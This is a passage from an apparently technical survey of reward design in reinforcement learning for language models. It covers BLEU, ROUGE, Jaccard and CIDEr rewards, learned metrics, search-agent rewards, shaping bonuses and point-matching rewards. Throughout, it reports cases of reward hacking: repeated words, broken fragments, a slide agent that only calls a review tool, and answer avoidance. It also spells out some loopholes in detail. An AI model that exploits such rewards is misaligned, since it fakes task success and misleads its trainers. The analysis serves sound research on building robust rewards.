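An n-gram that occurs once in the reference can match only once. BLEU has no recall term, so it needs a brevity penalty, BP. BP equals 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *c* is the answer's length and *r* is the reference's length.

ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, originally measured recall, though researchers often report an F1 version. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

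Suppose the reference is "the patient has no fever":

| Answer | Token Jaccard | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient has fever | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| the patient has high fever | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| the patient is afebrile | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| fever no has patient the | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| the reference, written twice | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

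The BLEU column uses a common smoothing method that adds one to every count. Without it, the first four answers would all score 0, because none shares a run of four words with the reference.

The first answer contradicts the reference, while the third restates it in medical terms. All four scores are higher for the first. In a GRPO group with only these two answers, training would make the false answer more likely and the true one less likely.

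A single wrong word lowers the score even less in a longer text. If the sentence about the fever is in the middle of a 300-word report, a copy of the report without the word "no" has a BLEU score of about 0.99.

### NVIDIA's code-Jaccard environment

NeMo RL, NVIDIA's library for reinforcement learning, includes a ready-made environment that scores computer code by token Jaccard. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.code_jaccard_environment* sets out the steps:

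1. Split the model's response and the reference solution wherever there is a space or line break.
2. Turn each list of tokens into a set.
3. Divide the number of shared tokens by the number in either set, or return 0 if both sets are empty.
4. Optionally, apply a length-ratio penalty "to discourage degenerate very short/long matches".

A companion guide, NVIDIA's *Environments for GRPO Training*, describes the penalty as a regular step in computing the reward, not an option. According to the guide, the environment labels a response "aligned" or "misaligned" using a threshold of 0.5. NVIDIA recommends the environment when running the code in a sandbox is unnecessary or impossible. It calls the score "a simplified scoring function" and suggests using semantic similarity models, BLEU or ROUGE instead in practice.

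Code shows how rough the simplification is. If the reference is `return a + b`, the response `return a - b` shares three of the five distinct tokens in the two texts, so it scores 0.6 and counts as aligned. The response `return a+b` does exactly what the reference does but scores only 0.2, because without spaces around the plus sign, "a+b" is treated as a single token that doesn't appear in the reference.

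NVIDIA gives no formula for the length-ratio penalty. A natural choice is to multiply the Jaccard score by the shorter length divided by the longer one, counting every word. On the fever example, that would give:

| Answer | Jaccard | Length ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patient has fever | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| the patient has high fever | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| the patient has fever fever | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
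| no fever | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| the reference, written ten times | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The length penalty lowers the score of the tenfold copy, which would get full marks under plain Jaccard. It has little effect on the answer that omits "no", which contradicts the reference but is only one word shorter, so it stays above the threshold for "aligned". If the model replaces "no" with "high", the lengths match and there is no penalty. The penalty also cuts the already low score of the correct answer "no fever" by more than half.

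The third row shows a new loophole. A model that has written "the patient has fever" can raise its reward from 0.64 to 0.80 by repeating the last word. The penalty removes the gain from long repetition but raises the reward for short repetition when it brings the answer closer to the length of the reference. Counting only distinct words when measuring length would close this loophole, but it would also remove the penalty on the tenfold copy.

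### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Researchers trained models on overlap scores for years before GRPO existed, and some of them asked people to rate the results. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. One version learned only from human-written summaries, another went on to reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third combined the two. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10:

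| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone had the highest ROUGE scores but the lowest ratings. Its most common fault was ending summaries with a string of short, broken sentences. One summary of an article about Formula 1 ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps", followed by single words and stray full stops. It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. When the reward was ROUGE-2, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

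The combined version adds the supervised loss to the reinforcement-learning loss. The supervised loss penalises words that are unlikely to follow the preceding ones, which discourages sentence fragments. Adding it lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points but produced the most readable summaries of the three versions. The summaries were not always accurate. One about Formula 1 described the driver Jenson Button as somebody's team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which makes no sense.

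Repetition was another fault. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), three people rated summaries of 20 articles. Six of the 20 summaries from a model trained on ROUGE-L contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the 20 from a model trained on a reward learned from human ratings. The second model's summaries also received clearly higher ratings overall.

### Captions trained on CIDEr

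CIDEr is an overlap score for image captions. It compares a caption's n-grams with those of several human captions for the same image, and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the dataset. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, found that 46.4% of the captions from a model trained on CIDEr ended in phrases such as "with a" or "on a", while none of the supervised model's captions did. One caption from the CIDEr-trained model, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1, far above that model's average of 101.8.

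Cutting off these endings lowered the average to 96.1, so the fragments were earning reward. This is probably because "with a" occurs in many human captions, so the model could get credit for those words and stop before risking a wrong noun.

Guo and colleagues fixed this by restricting the model's choice of words during training. The model could add a word only if the resulting run of three or four words had appeared at least five times in the training captions. That left 56 possible next words on average, instead of more than 9,000, and the broken endings disappeared. The best restricted model scored 102.0 on CIDEr. The comparable unrestricted model scored 105.7, or 100.8 without its broken endings. In 1,000 human comparisons, people preferred the restricted model's caption 400 times and the unrestricted model's 251 times, with 349 ties.

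Fluent captions can still be wrong. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, list captions that their model produced during training. For a video of a man and a woman swimming in a pool, "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool" scored 192.5. As in the fever example, the caption has one wrong word among many matching ones.

They added a classifier that estimates whether the human caption implies the model's caption. If the probability is below 0.33, the reward falls by a fixed amount, roughly the average score of the supervised model. They give this amount for one dataset, where it was 45 points. A deduction of that size would leave the whale caption with 147.5, so the check lowers the reward for a false caption but does not always remove the incentive to produce one. Raters found captions from the model trained with this penalty more relevant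 than those from plain CIDEr training in 18.4% of cases and less relevant in 11.6%, with the rest tied.

Training on CIDEr did help overall. Pasunuru and Bansal's raters preferred the plain CIDEr model to the supervised one for relevance, by 21.6% to 13.6%. Training on BLEU, however, raised the BLEU score but lowered human ratings below the supervised model's.

*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) gives two tests for a metric: captions that people consider good should get high scores, and captions that get high scores should be good. The SPICE metric, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions and largely ignores grammar, passed the first test. It failed the second because a model trained on it wrote long, looping captions such as "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". As with the recall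 score for critiques, the second test is what matters for a reward.

Combining SPICE with CIDEr worked better. Raters judged captions for 492 images, and the combination produced 4 percentage points more acceptable captions than a blend of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR (another overlap score) and ROUGE. The model trained on the blend nevertheless scored higher on all four of those metrics. Both models beat supervised training, which produced acceptable captions for 38% of the images.

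Captioning has a loophole similar to "fever fever". CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr, lowers a caption's score steeply as its length moves away from the reference's. *CIDEr-R* (2021) found that models trained on CIDEr-D with only one reference per image learned to repeat words, and attributed this to the strict length penalty. A more flexible penalty led to shorter, summary-like captions. Some newer work doesn't use word overlap. *CCCaption* (2026) rewards a caption for recall (the share of the image's facts that it covers) and precision (the share of its own facts that the image supports).

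### Learned metrics amplify their errors too

A designer can replace word counting with a model trained on human judgements. The model could learn that "no" matters, but it will also make mistakes that reinforcement learning can exploit. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three ways a learned metric comes to favour bad text.

The first is a systematic error in the human labels. To show how small the error can be, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell valid Sudoku grids from invalid ones. Of a million training grids, 500 were invalid but labeled "valid". All 500 ended in a 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data from the same source, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7.

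The classifier's estimated probability of validity then served as the reward for a model that completes partly filled grids. This model came to exploit the labeling error, which affected 0.05% of the labels. Its reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of its completed grids ended in 7, but the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout training. A model trained only on the grids labeled "valid", including the 500 mislabeled ones, completed 74.7% of grids correctly.

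The second cause is a correlation in the data that has nothing to do with quality. In a set of expert-annotated translations, 98.3% of ellipses ("...") had no error marked on them. A translation model trained on a metric learned from this set put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for supervised training.

The third cause is text unlike anything the metric was trained on. Pang and colleagues rewarded a summariser for being faithful to its source, using a metric trained only on summaries of at least seven tokens. More than 90% of the resulting summaries had at most two tokens. Because the metric had not been trained on such short summaries, its scores for them were arbitrary, and they happened to be high.

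The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, but the ellipses appeared despite a fairly strong penalty. Pang and colleagues also discuss collecting new human judgements of the model's latest outputs, so that the metric can be trained to detect each new fault as it appears. This works as long as there is money for enough rounds of annotation.

### Search agents: exact match or token F1

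Word overlap seems safer as a reward for short factual answers, because there is less text to pad and usually only one right answer. The main application is training search agents, and studies disagree about whether token F1 is a better reward for them than exact match.

*R1-Searcher* (2025) compared token F1 with exact match and with a looser version that accepts any answer containing the reference. Token F1 gave the best final results and the longest responses. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their results can stand beside those that Jayadas and colleagues obtained with a model of 0.8 billion, because both teams measured exact-match accuracy on the same seven benchmarks:

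| Study and model size | Exact-match reward | Token F1 reward | Token F1 with an incentive to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 7 billion | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.429 |
| Xu and colleagues, 3 billion | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.321 |
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8 billion | 0.271 | 0.305 | 0.307 |

Xu and colleagues traced the poor result to models that stopped answering. When the overall score dropped during training, the models were also answering a smaller share of questions, while their accuracy on the questions they answered stayed fairly stable. To fix this, Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. This stopped the collapse and made token F1 the best of the three rewards on both models.

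They explain the collapse by saying that a missing answer and a wrong one both receive zero reward, so the model has no reason to work out an answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because exact match also gives both zero and gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so it should provide even less reason to answer. Their comparison also lacks an exact-match run with the two penalties, so some of the improvement may come from the penalties themselves rather than from combining them with F1.

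The F1 model also padded its answers somewhat. Early in training, before any collapse, they were about 18% longer on average than the exact-match model's (2.85 against 2.42). An extra word can turn a right answer into a wrong one under exact match. But the 7-billion-parameter F1 model also scored lower when the benchmarks used token F1 (0.471 against 0.496), so padding alone does not explain the gap.

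In the 0.8-billion-parameter study, the exact-match models often failed to answer. At the end of training, 9.7% to 35.6% of their rollouts hit the 8,192-token limit, depending on the random seed, compared with about 1% under either F1 reward. In both studies, models trained with the reward that performed worse left more questions unanswered. How a reward scores a nearly right answer may matter less than whether the model keeps answering.

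Jayadas and colleagues point out that their token F1 reward had no protection against answer avoidance either, but did not cause it. Neither model size nor the use of a format reward predicts when the collapse happens, and Jayadas and colleagues leave the cause open. The two teams also trained on different questions and with different algorithms (PPO for Xu and colleagues, GRPO for Jayadas and colleagues).

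Training reward curves are a poor guide to which reward function is working. In one set of runs by Jayadas and colleagues, token F1 with the 0.1 floor reached the highest peak reward, 0.358, but its peak exact-match rate during training was the lowest of the three, 20.5%. The exact-match run peaked at a reward of 0.216, with 21.6% of answers correct. The floor raised the reward curve by giving credit to well-formed wrong answers.

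Designers who build on token F1 can also introduce new loopholes. *SAAS* (2026) uses token F1 as the accuracy reward for a search agent and subtracts a small amount for each unnecessary search, but only if F1 equals 1. This condition keeps the agent from sacrificing accuracy to avoid searches, but it also exempts nearly perfect answers from the deduction. Suppose the deduction is 0.05 per unnecessary search and the agent has made five. The exact answer, "Abraham Lincoln", then earns 0.75, while "President Abraham Lincoln" earns its full F1 of 0.8. *SAAS* does not report that its agent learned to exploit this, and a smaller deduction would weaken the incentive.

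### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that BLEU can work well as a reward for open-ended writing, despite the earlier results with summaries and captions. They first tested how often BLEU picks the same answer as a human from a pair of chatbot responses. With reference answers from five strong language models, BLEU agreed with people 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference, and fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a very weak model.

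That is the first of Liu and colleagues' tests, and many metrics pass it and still fail as rewards. So Chang and colleagues also trained models on BLEU with GRPO, and compared them with models trained on the 8-billion-parameter reward model or by supervised training on the same references. These are average scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, with another language model as the judge:

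| Starting model | Before training | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Models trained with BLEU as the reward scored close to those trained with the reward model in the first row, 2.4 points lower in the second and slightly higher in the third. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from the BLEU signal and not just from running GRPO. The larger model trained with BLEU also gave more factual answers than the version trained with the reward model on two of three question sets, and was about equally factual on the third.

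The human evaluation is weaker evidence. Two people compared 120 pairs of answers. One judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%, so the second rater preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5%. Both raters co-wrote the paper, but they had not helped set up the comparison and did not know which model had written each answer.

Chang and colleagues looked for signs of reward hacking. The Qwen models trained on BLEU began many answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller model did so 51.6% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so it could hardly have raised the BLEU score. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a habit the models already had.

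Their set-up differs from the earlier work in ways that could explain the better result. The captioning and summarisation networks were small and had learned to write from one dataset. The Qwen models could write fluently before training, so most of the answers in a group of eight would be readable, and differences in BLEU could reflect content and format. Llama was initially worse at following instructions, and Chang and colleagues gave it a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning.

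The references were also much longer than a caption of about ten words. A fragment like "with a" can noticeably change a caption's score, but it has little effect on the score of an answer several hundred words long. The drawback is that a single false word also has little effect, as in the 300-word medical report. This matters less for writing tasks, which made up most of the training prompts, than for tasks where a correct answer depends on one fact. BLEU agreed poorly with human preferences on mathematics, where two correct answers can look quite different.

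Training was also short, with one pass through 5,000 prompts in batches of four, or about 1,250 updates. Liu and colleagues followed their captioning runs for up to a million updates. A model that starts out fluent may not learn to exploit BLEU's flaws in so few updates, and the published results do not show what would happen in a longer run.

Finally, Chang and colleagues chose the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.3 after training on hard prompts and 40.7 after training on random ones. After training on easy prompts, it averaged 33.4, slightly below its 34.3 before training. When an answer already resembles the reference, perhaps most of the remaining gain in BLEU comes from matching its exact wording.

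No experiment varied all of these conditions separately, so it is unclear which of them a designer would need to copy. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* also reports contrary evidence from the same kind of task. It used GRPO to train models to write long answers, with either ROUGE-L, the similarity score BERTScore, or a small model trained on human quality ratings as the reward. Human raters preferred the answers from the model trained with the last of these rewards.

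## Credit for intermediate steps

An agent that searches the web, edits files or plays a text game may take dozens of actions before a scorer can judge the result. Designers therefore often reward useful steps along the way. The weakness is that an agent may be able to collect this credit more than once, which it cannot do with a score for a finished answer.

### Collecting the same credit repeatedly

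Suppose an agent plays a text game in which it has to fetch a treasure from a cellar. Bringing back the treasure gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. To guide the agent, the designer adds a reward of 0.1 each time it unlocks the cellar door. The agent can lock the door again and repeat the step. If the game allows 40 moves, the agent can unlock and lock the door 20 times for a total reward of 2.0, compared with only 1.1 for unlocking it once and fetching the treasure.

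Many reinforcement-learning methods discount later rewards by multiplying them by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Discounting does not help much here. With γ = 0.99 and no limit on moves, an agent that unlocks the door on every second move, for a reward of 0.1 each time, earns a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

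The designer of the text game could reward only the first unlocking. That works here, but in a larger game the designer would have to find every step that an agent can repeat. A more general solution is to subtract the 0.1 reward when the agent locks the door.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed when such extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. In the text game, the potential could be 0.1 while the door is unlocked and 0 while it is locked. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra

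γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

on top of the game's own reward. Over three moves, from *s*₀ to *s*₃, the discounted extras add up to

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + γ²(γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)) = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the game ends at *s*₃ and the designer gives all final states a potential of 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, and the best policy without the extra rewards is still the best with them.

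The proof needs three conditions. The potential must depend only on the state, the extras must use the same γ as the rest of training, and the potential must be 0 when the game ends. (If the game never ends, a γ below 1 makes the leftover term vanish, as long as the potentials are bounded.) The last condition is easy to forget. This table shows the total reward in the text game without discounting, with and without it:

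| What the agent does | 0.1 per unlocking | Potential, kept at the end | Potential, 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocks the door and fetches the treasure | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fetches the treasure through a window | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unlocks and locks the door 20 times | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocks the door, then waits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Basing the intermediate reward on a potential is enough to stop the agent from going through the door repeatedly to collect reward. But if the agent keeps the potential at the end of the episode, it still earns more for reaching the treasure through the door than through the window, though the designer only wanted it to reach the treasure.

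Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer assumes nothing about how the environment works, differences of potential are the only extra rewards for moving between states that are sure to leave the best policy unchanged. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check each case.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the environment's rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective. Shaping also does not correct a flawed original reward, because a bad policy that is optimal under that reward remains optimal after shaping.

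### NLPGym pays for changes in F1

When NLPGym spreads its F1 reward over the steps, it pays the change in F1 after each one, as Ramamurthy and colleagues describe. Take the Reuters story about Nerco, with the true topics *acq*, *crude* and *nat-gas*, and suppose a policy also adds the wrong topic *wheat*:

| Label added | F1 afterwards | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| *crude* | 0.50 | +0.50 |
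| *wheat* | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| *acq* | 0.67 | +0.27 |
| *nat-gas* | 0.86 | +0.19 |

The four rewards add up to 0.86, the final F1. Without discounting, the sum always equals the final F1 because the intermediate F1 scores cancel, just as the potentials do. The policy therefore cannot gain by making progress, undoing it and making it again. The stepwise reward equals the end-of-episode reward plus potential-based shaping, with the current F1 as the potential.

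The best policy is therefore the same as with a single F1 reward at the end, and it has the same faults. When two rival topics are equally likely, naming both still gets a higher average reward than naming one, and always answering *earn* still gets about 0.37 on Reuters.

The experiments used a discount of 0.99 but used the plain difference in F1 as the reward, so the cancellation was not exact. Adding the three correct topics in a row gives a return of 0.993 instead of 1, and in a 25-word sentence a change in F1 at the last word counts about a fifth less than the same change at the first. This slightly favours early progress, but the agent cannot farm reward because the labelling environment has no action for removing a topic and the tagging environment never returns to an earlier word.

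Stepwise rewards help only if the training method uses each one separately. Ramamurthy and colleagues used PPO and DQN, which both do this. Standard GRPO uses only a rollout's total reward, so it would treat the two versions of NLPGym's reward identically.

### The slide agent that only reviewed

Even a small bonus outside the potential removes the guarantee. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make business presentations. The model has 14 tools and up to 35 turns. The tools search the web, write an outline, create or edit slides, review the deck and finish it. Each action earns the change in the deck's quality score, plus 0.01 if it succeeds, 0.1 if it successfully finishes the deck, or −0.02 if it fails.

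Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe this as potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy. That description fits the change in quality but not the 0.01, which an agent can collect every turn without changing anything. The review tool, `review_deck`, reports success for any deck, even one with no slides.

After 1,000 training steps, the model called `review_deck` on all 35 turns. It produced no slides and earned 35 × 0.01 = 0.35. The model saved after 300 steps took two productive actions and then reviewed for the remaining 33 turns. The reward during training gave no warning:

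| Training steps | Average training reward | Deck quality at the end of this period |
|---|---|---|
| 150–199 | −0.655 | 0.724 |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 500 and later | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0 |

At step 200 the model completed 46 of 48 presentations, compared with 34 for the untrained model. At step 300 it completed none, although its reward had risen. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam had taken the large spread in rewards at step 300 as a sign of healthy variety until they looked at the model's outputs.

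The 0.01 bonus cannot be the whole explanation, because making slides should still have earned more. A deck of quality 0.72, finished in 22 successful turns, would earn about 1.0 under the stepwise formula, nearly three times as much as reviewing. The penalties probably mattered more, since the score used for the GRPO updates subtracted 1 point for a failed tool call and 2 for an unreadable one. Reviewing let the model avoid both. The best training rewards late in the run were exactly 0 and came from successful reviews, so the model seems to have been avoiding penalties more than collecting bonuses.

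Each group contained only two outputs, so GRPO gave the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference. A review that scored 0 got +1 when the other output was a failed attempt to make a slide, which scored lower. Each output was limited to 1,024 tokens, too few for a whole presentation, so actions that help only many turns later probably got little credit.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute the failure to the bonus, the group size and the lack of a penalty on drift from the original model. They recommend either penalizing calls to tools that only report on the state or reducing the reward for each successive call. If the bonus halved with every review, for example, all reviews together could never earn more than 0.02. A fixed penalty per call is simpler but also discourages useful reviews. Removing the bonus would make a review worth 0, but that alone might not have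 prevented this run's failure, because a failed call still scored lower.

They also suggest penalties for repetition, a final reward large enough to dominate the step rewards, and stopping training when the reward levels off. Here that would have been too late, because the reward was still rising at step 300, and the model had stopped making slides by then.

### Matching points in a reference solution

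Long mathematical solutions raise a similar problem, because a model may do most of the work correctly and still get nothing for a wrong final answer. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, give credit for the intermediate results in a reference solution. The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits the reference solution into "reasoning points", usually between six and twelve for a hard problem. The last is the final answer.
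2. The trained model writes an attempt, which the program cuts into segments, usually four of equal length.
3. After each segment, a judge model reads the attempt so far and marks which points it contains. The judge has to quote the passage that matches each point.
4. The segment earns the number of newly reached points.

One problem asks for the number of public high schools in an invented place. Three of the nine points an attempt can reach are that there are eight private middle schools, that the total is *x* + 8, and that *x* is 3. Writing *x* = 3 again in a later segment earns no more credit, because the attempt has already reached that point. Unlike standard GRPO, the method gives segments separate advantages, so it can reinforce the segments that made progress without reinforcing those that didn't.

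The judge checks whether the attempt states the right intermediate result, not whether the argument for it is sound. The judge therefore doesn't have to check every step, but a model can earn credit by guessing intermediate values.

#### Why simple counting changes the best policy

One attempt at the school problem might reach eight of the nine points but never give the answer, while another takes a shorter route to the correct answer and contains only three of the points. Simple counting gives the failed attempt 8/9 and the correct one 3/9. A model trained on this reward would learn to imitate the reference solution even when it could produce a better one.

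Fu and colleagues fix this with a graph that records which points depend on which others. Under a rule they call shortcutting, a point counts as reached once the attempt has reached every point that depends on it, even if the point itself never appears in the attempt. All points lead to the final answer, so a correct answer earns credit for every point, and the shorter solution now earns 9/9.

The segment rewards add up to the number of points reached at the end, which equals the maximum only if the attempt reaches the answer. So if some policy always finds the answer, this reward and an all-or-nothing reward have the same best policies.

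The point reward can rank a policy that never finds the answer above one that sometimes does. Suppose the best available policy finds the answer in 30% of attempts and reaches no points in the rest, while another always reaches eight of the nine points but never the answer. The second policy earns a higher average reward, 0.89 compared with 0.30. True potential-based shaping would avoid this by subtracting the credit when an attempt fails. Fu and colleagues deliberately leave the credit in place, because otherwise every failed attempt would again receive a total reward of zero.

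The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. For real mathematics problems, a language model writes the dependency graphs, under instructions not to let a final answer replace specific derivations or case analyses. In the accompanying worked example, following all the rules from the final answer covers only eight of the nine other points. A correct solution that takes another route could therefore miss full marks.

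#### What it gained

The advantage should grow with the length of the task. If a model solves each of *n* independent subproblems with probability 0.7, it solves all of them 24% of the time when *n* is 4 and 0.3% when *n* is 16. Fu and colleagues analyze the ratio of the average training update to its random variation. Under their formulas, going from 4 to 16 subproblems lowers this ratio roughly 8.5-fold with an all-or-nothing reward, halves it with one partial-credit total per attempt, and doubles it with a separate reward for each subproblem.

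They tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on generated word problems of three lengths. These are the shares it solved after training:

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Final answer only | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Judge checks whether each step is correct | 0.329 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Points, one total per attempt | 0.758 | 0.334 | 0.089 |
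| Points, separate for each segment | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |

Segment rewards did slightly worse than a final-answer reward on the shortest problems, but about twice as well on the longest. Rewarding correct steps did poorly at every length, perhaps because a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem.

The point rewards in this table also included a reward for the final answer. Without it, the model solved only 0.063 of the longest problems, barely more than before training. Fu and colleagues explain that the final-answer reward teaches the model to write its answer in the right format and within the token limit. Restoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowered the result almost as much, from 0.191 to 0.071.

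A harder test used 382 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 of its attempts. Fu and colleagues trained the model with a limit of either 4,096 or 8,192 tokens per attempt, then tested it with a limit of 16,384:

| Training | One attempt, 4K limit | Best of eight, 4K limit | One attempt, 8K limit | Best of eight, 8K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
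| Points without shortcutting | 0.021 | 0.093 | 0.041 | 0.117 |
| Points with shortcutting | 0.035 | 0.148 | 0.039 | 0.125 |

The model learned nothing from the final-answer reward because it almost never received it. Points for intermediate steps raised the chance of solving a problem from 0.4% to almost 4%, a large relative gain, but nearly all attempts were still wrong. Shortcutting clearly helped under the shorter limit but made little difference under the longer one.

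With the 8K-token limit, the model tended to guess the answer and stop early, which Fu and colleagues suspect it did to finish within the limit. With 4K tokens it could not finish, so it could earn credit only by reaching intermediate points. Shortcutting may further encourage guessing, because a lucky answer earns credit for all the work the model skipped.

On more ordinary mathematics problems, the method had no consistent advantage. Another 4-billion-parameter model solved 45.9% of the test problems when trained with point rewards and 44.1% when trained with a final-answer reward. Point rewards led to a higher score on the HMMT 2025 competition (37.9% versus 35.4%) but a lower one on AIME 2025 (53.5% versus 56.0%).

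### A near miss worth 0.6

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward designed for a single competition problem. The problem asks how many pairs of integers *x* and *y* from −100 to 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*), so the solutions lie on two lines, one with 67 solutions and the other with 51. The pair (0, 0) lies on both, so the answer is 117, and a solver who counts that pair twice gets 118.

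The reward is 1 for 117 and 0.6 for 118. For any other answer, a judge model checks five milestones:

| Milestone | Credit |
|---|---|
| Starts a correct algebraic approach | 0.05 |
| Finds how *x* and *y* are related | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the solutions on at least one line | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the pair that both lines share | 0.25 |

Later milestones earn more so that the model has a reason to continue. If every milestone earned 0.15, stopping after three would earn 0.45, but under this scheme it earns 0.20. The reward then falls by 0.3 if the model repeats itself without reaching the right answer, and by 0.5 if it does not put its final answer in the required box. The reward cannot fall below 0.

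An attempt that completes the first four milestones and boxes 118 earns 0.6, because the near-miss rule replaces the milestone total of 0.35. An attempt that completes three milestones, repeats itself and never boxes an answer totals 0.20 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.6, which the floor raises to 0.

The judge records each milestone only as present or absent, so repeating one cannot earn its credit twice. The loop penalty is an extra safeguard, but the floor limits its effect. An attempt with three milestones and a wrong boxed answer already drops to 0 if it loops, so more repetition adds no further penalty. Oddly, the near-miss rule lets an attempt that writes 118 with no working earn 0.6, while one that completes four milestones and then boxes 116 through an arithmetic slip earns 0.35.

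Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%, and training with the milestone reward raised it to 92.2%. Intermediate credit can therefore lead a model to an answer it rarely finds by itself. Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem, with milestones and a near miss chosen for that problem, so the result is not evidence that the model became better at mathematics.

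Clay and colleagues also started from a version of the model that they had trained not to give the correct answer. The milestone reward for this version climbed to about 0.6, but the model never answered 117 in testing. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But a model that had simply learned to answer 118 would earn the same reward.

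## Adding up credit for format, tests and rubric items

Many training rewards are sums. A scorer checks several things separately, for example whether an answer is correct, follows the required format and stays under a length limit. It then adds the results, with a weight for each:

reward = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Each *r* is usually 0 or 1, and the weights often add up to 1. Each part can earn credit only once per answer, unlike the bonus for unlocking a door. But some parts are much easier to satisfy than others, and a model may learn to satisfy only the easy ones.

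### Format credit and gates

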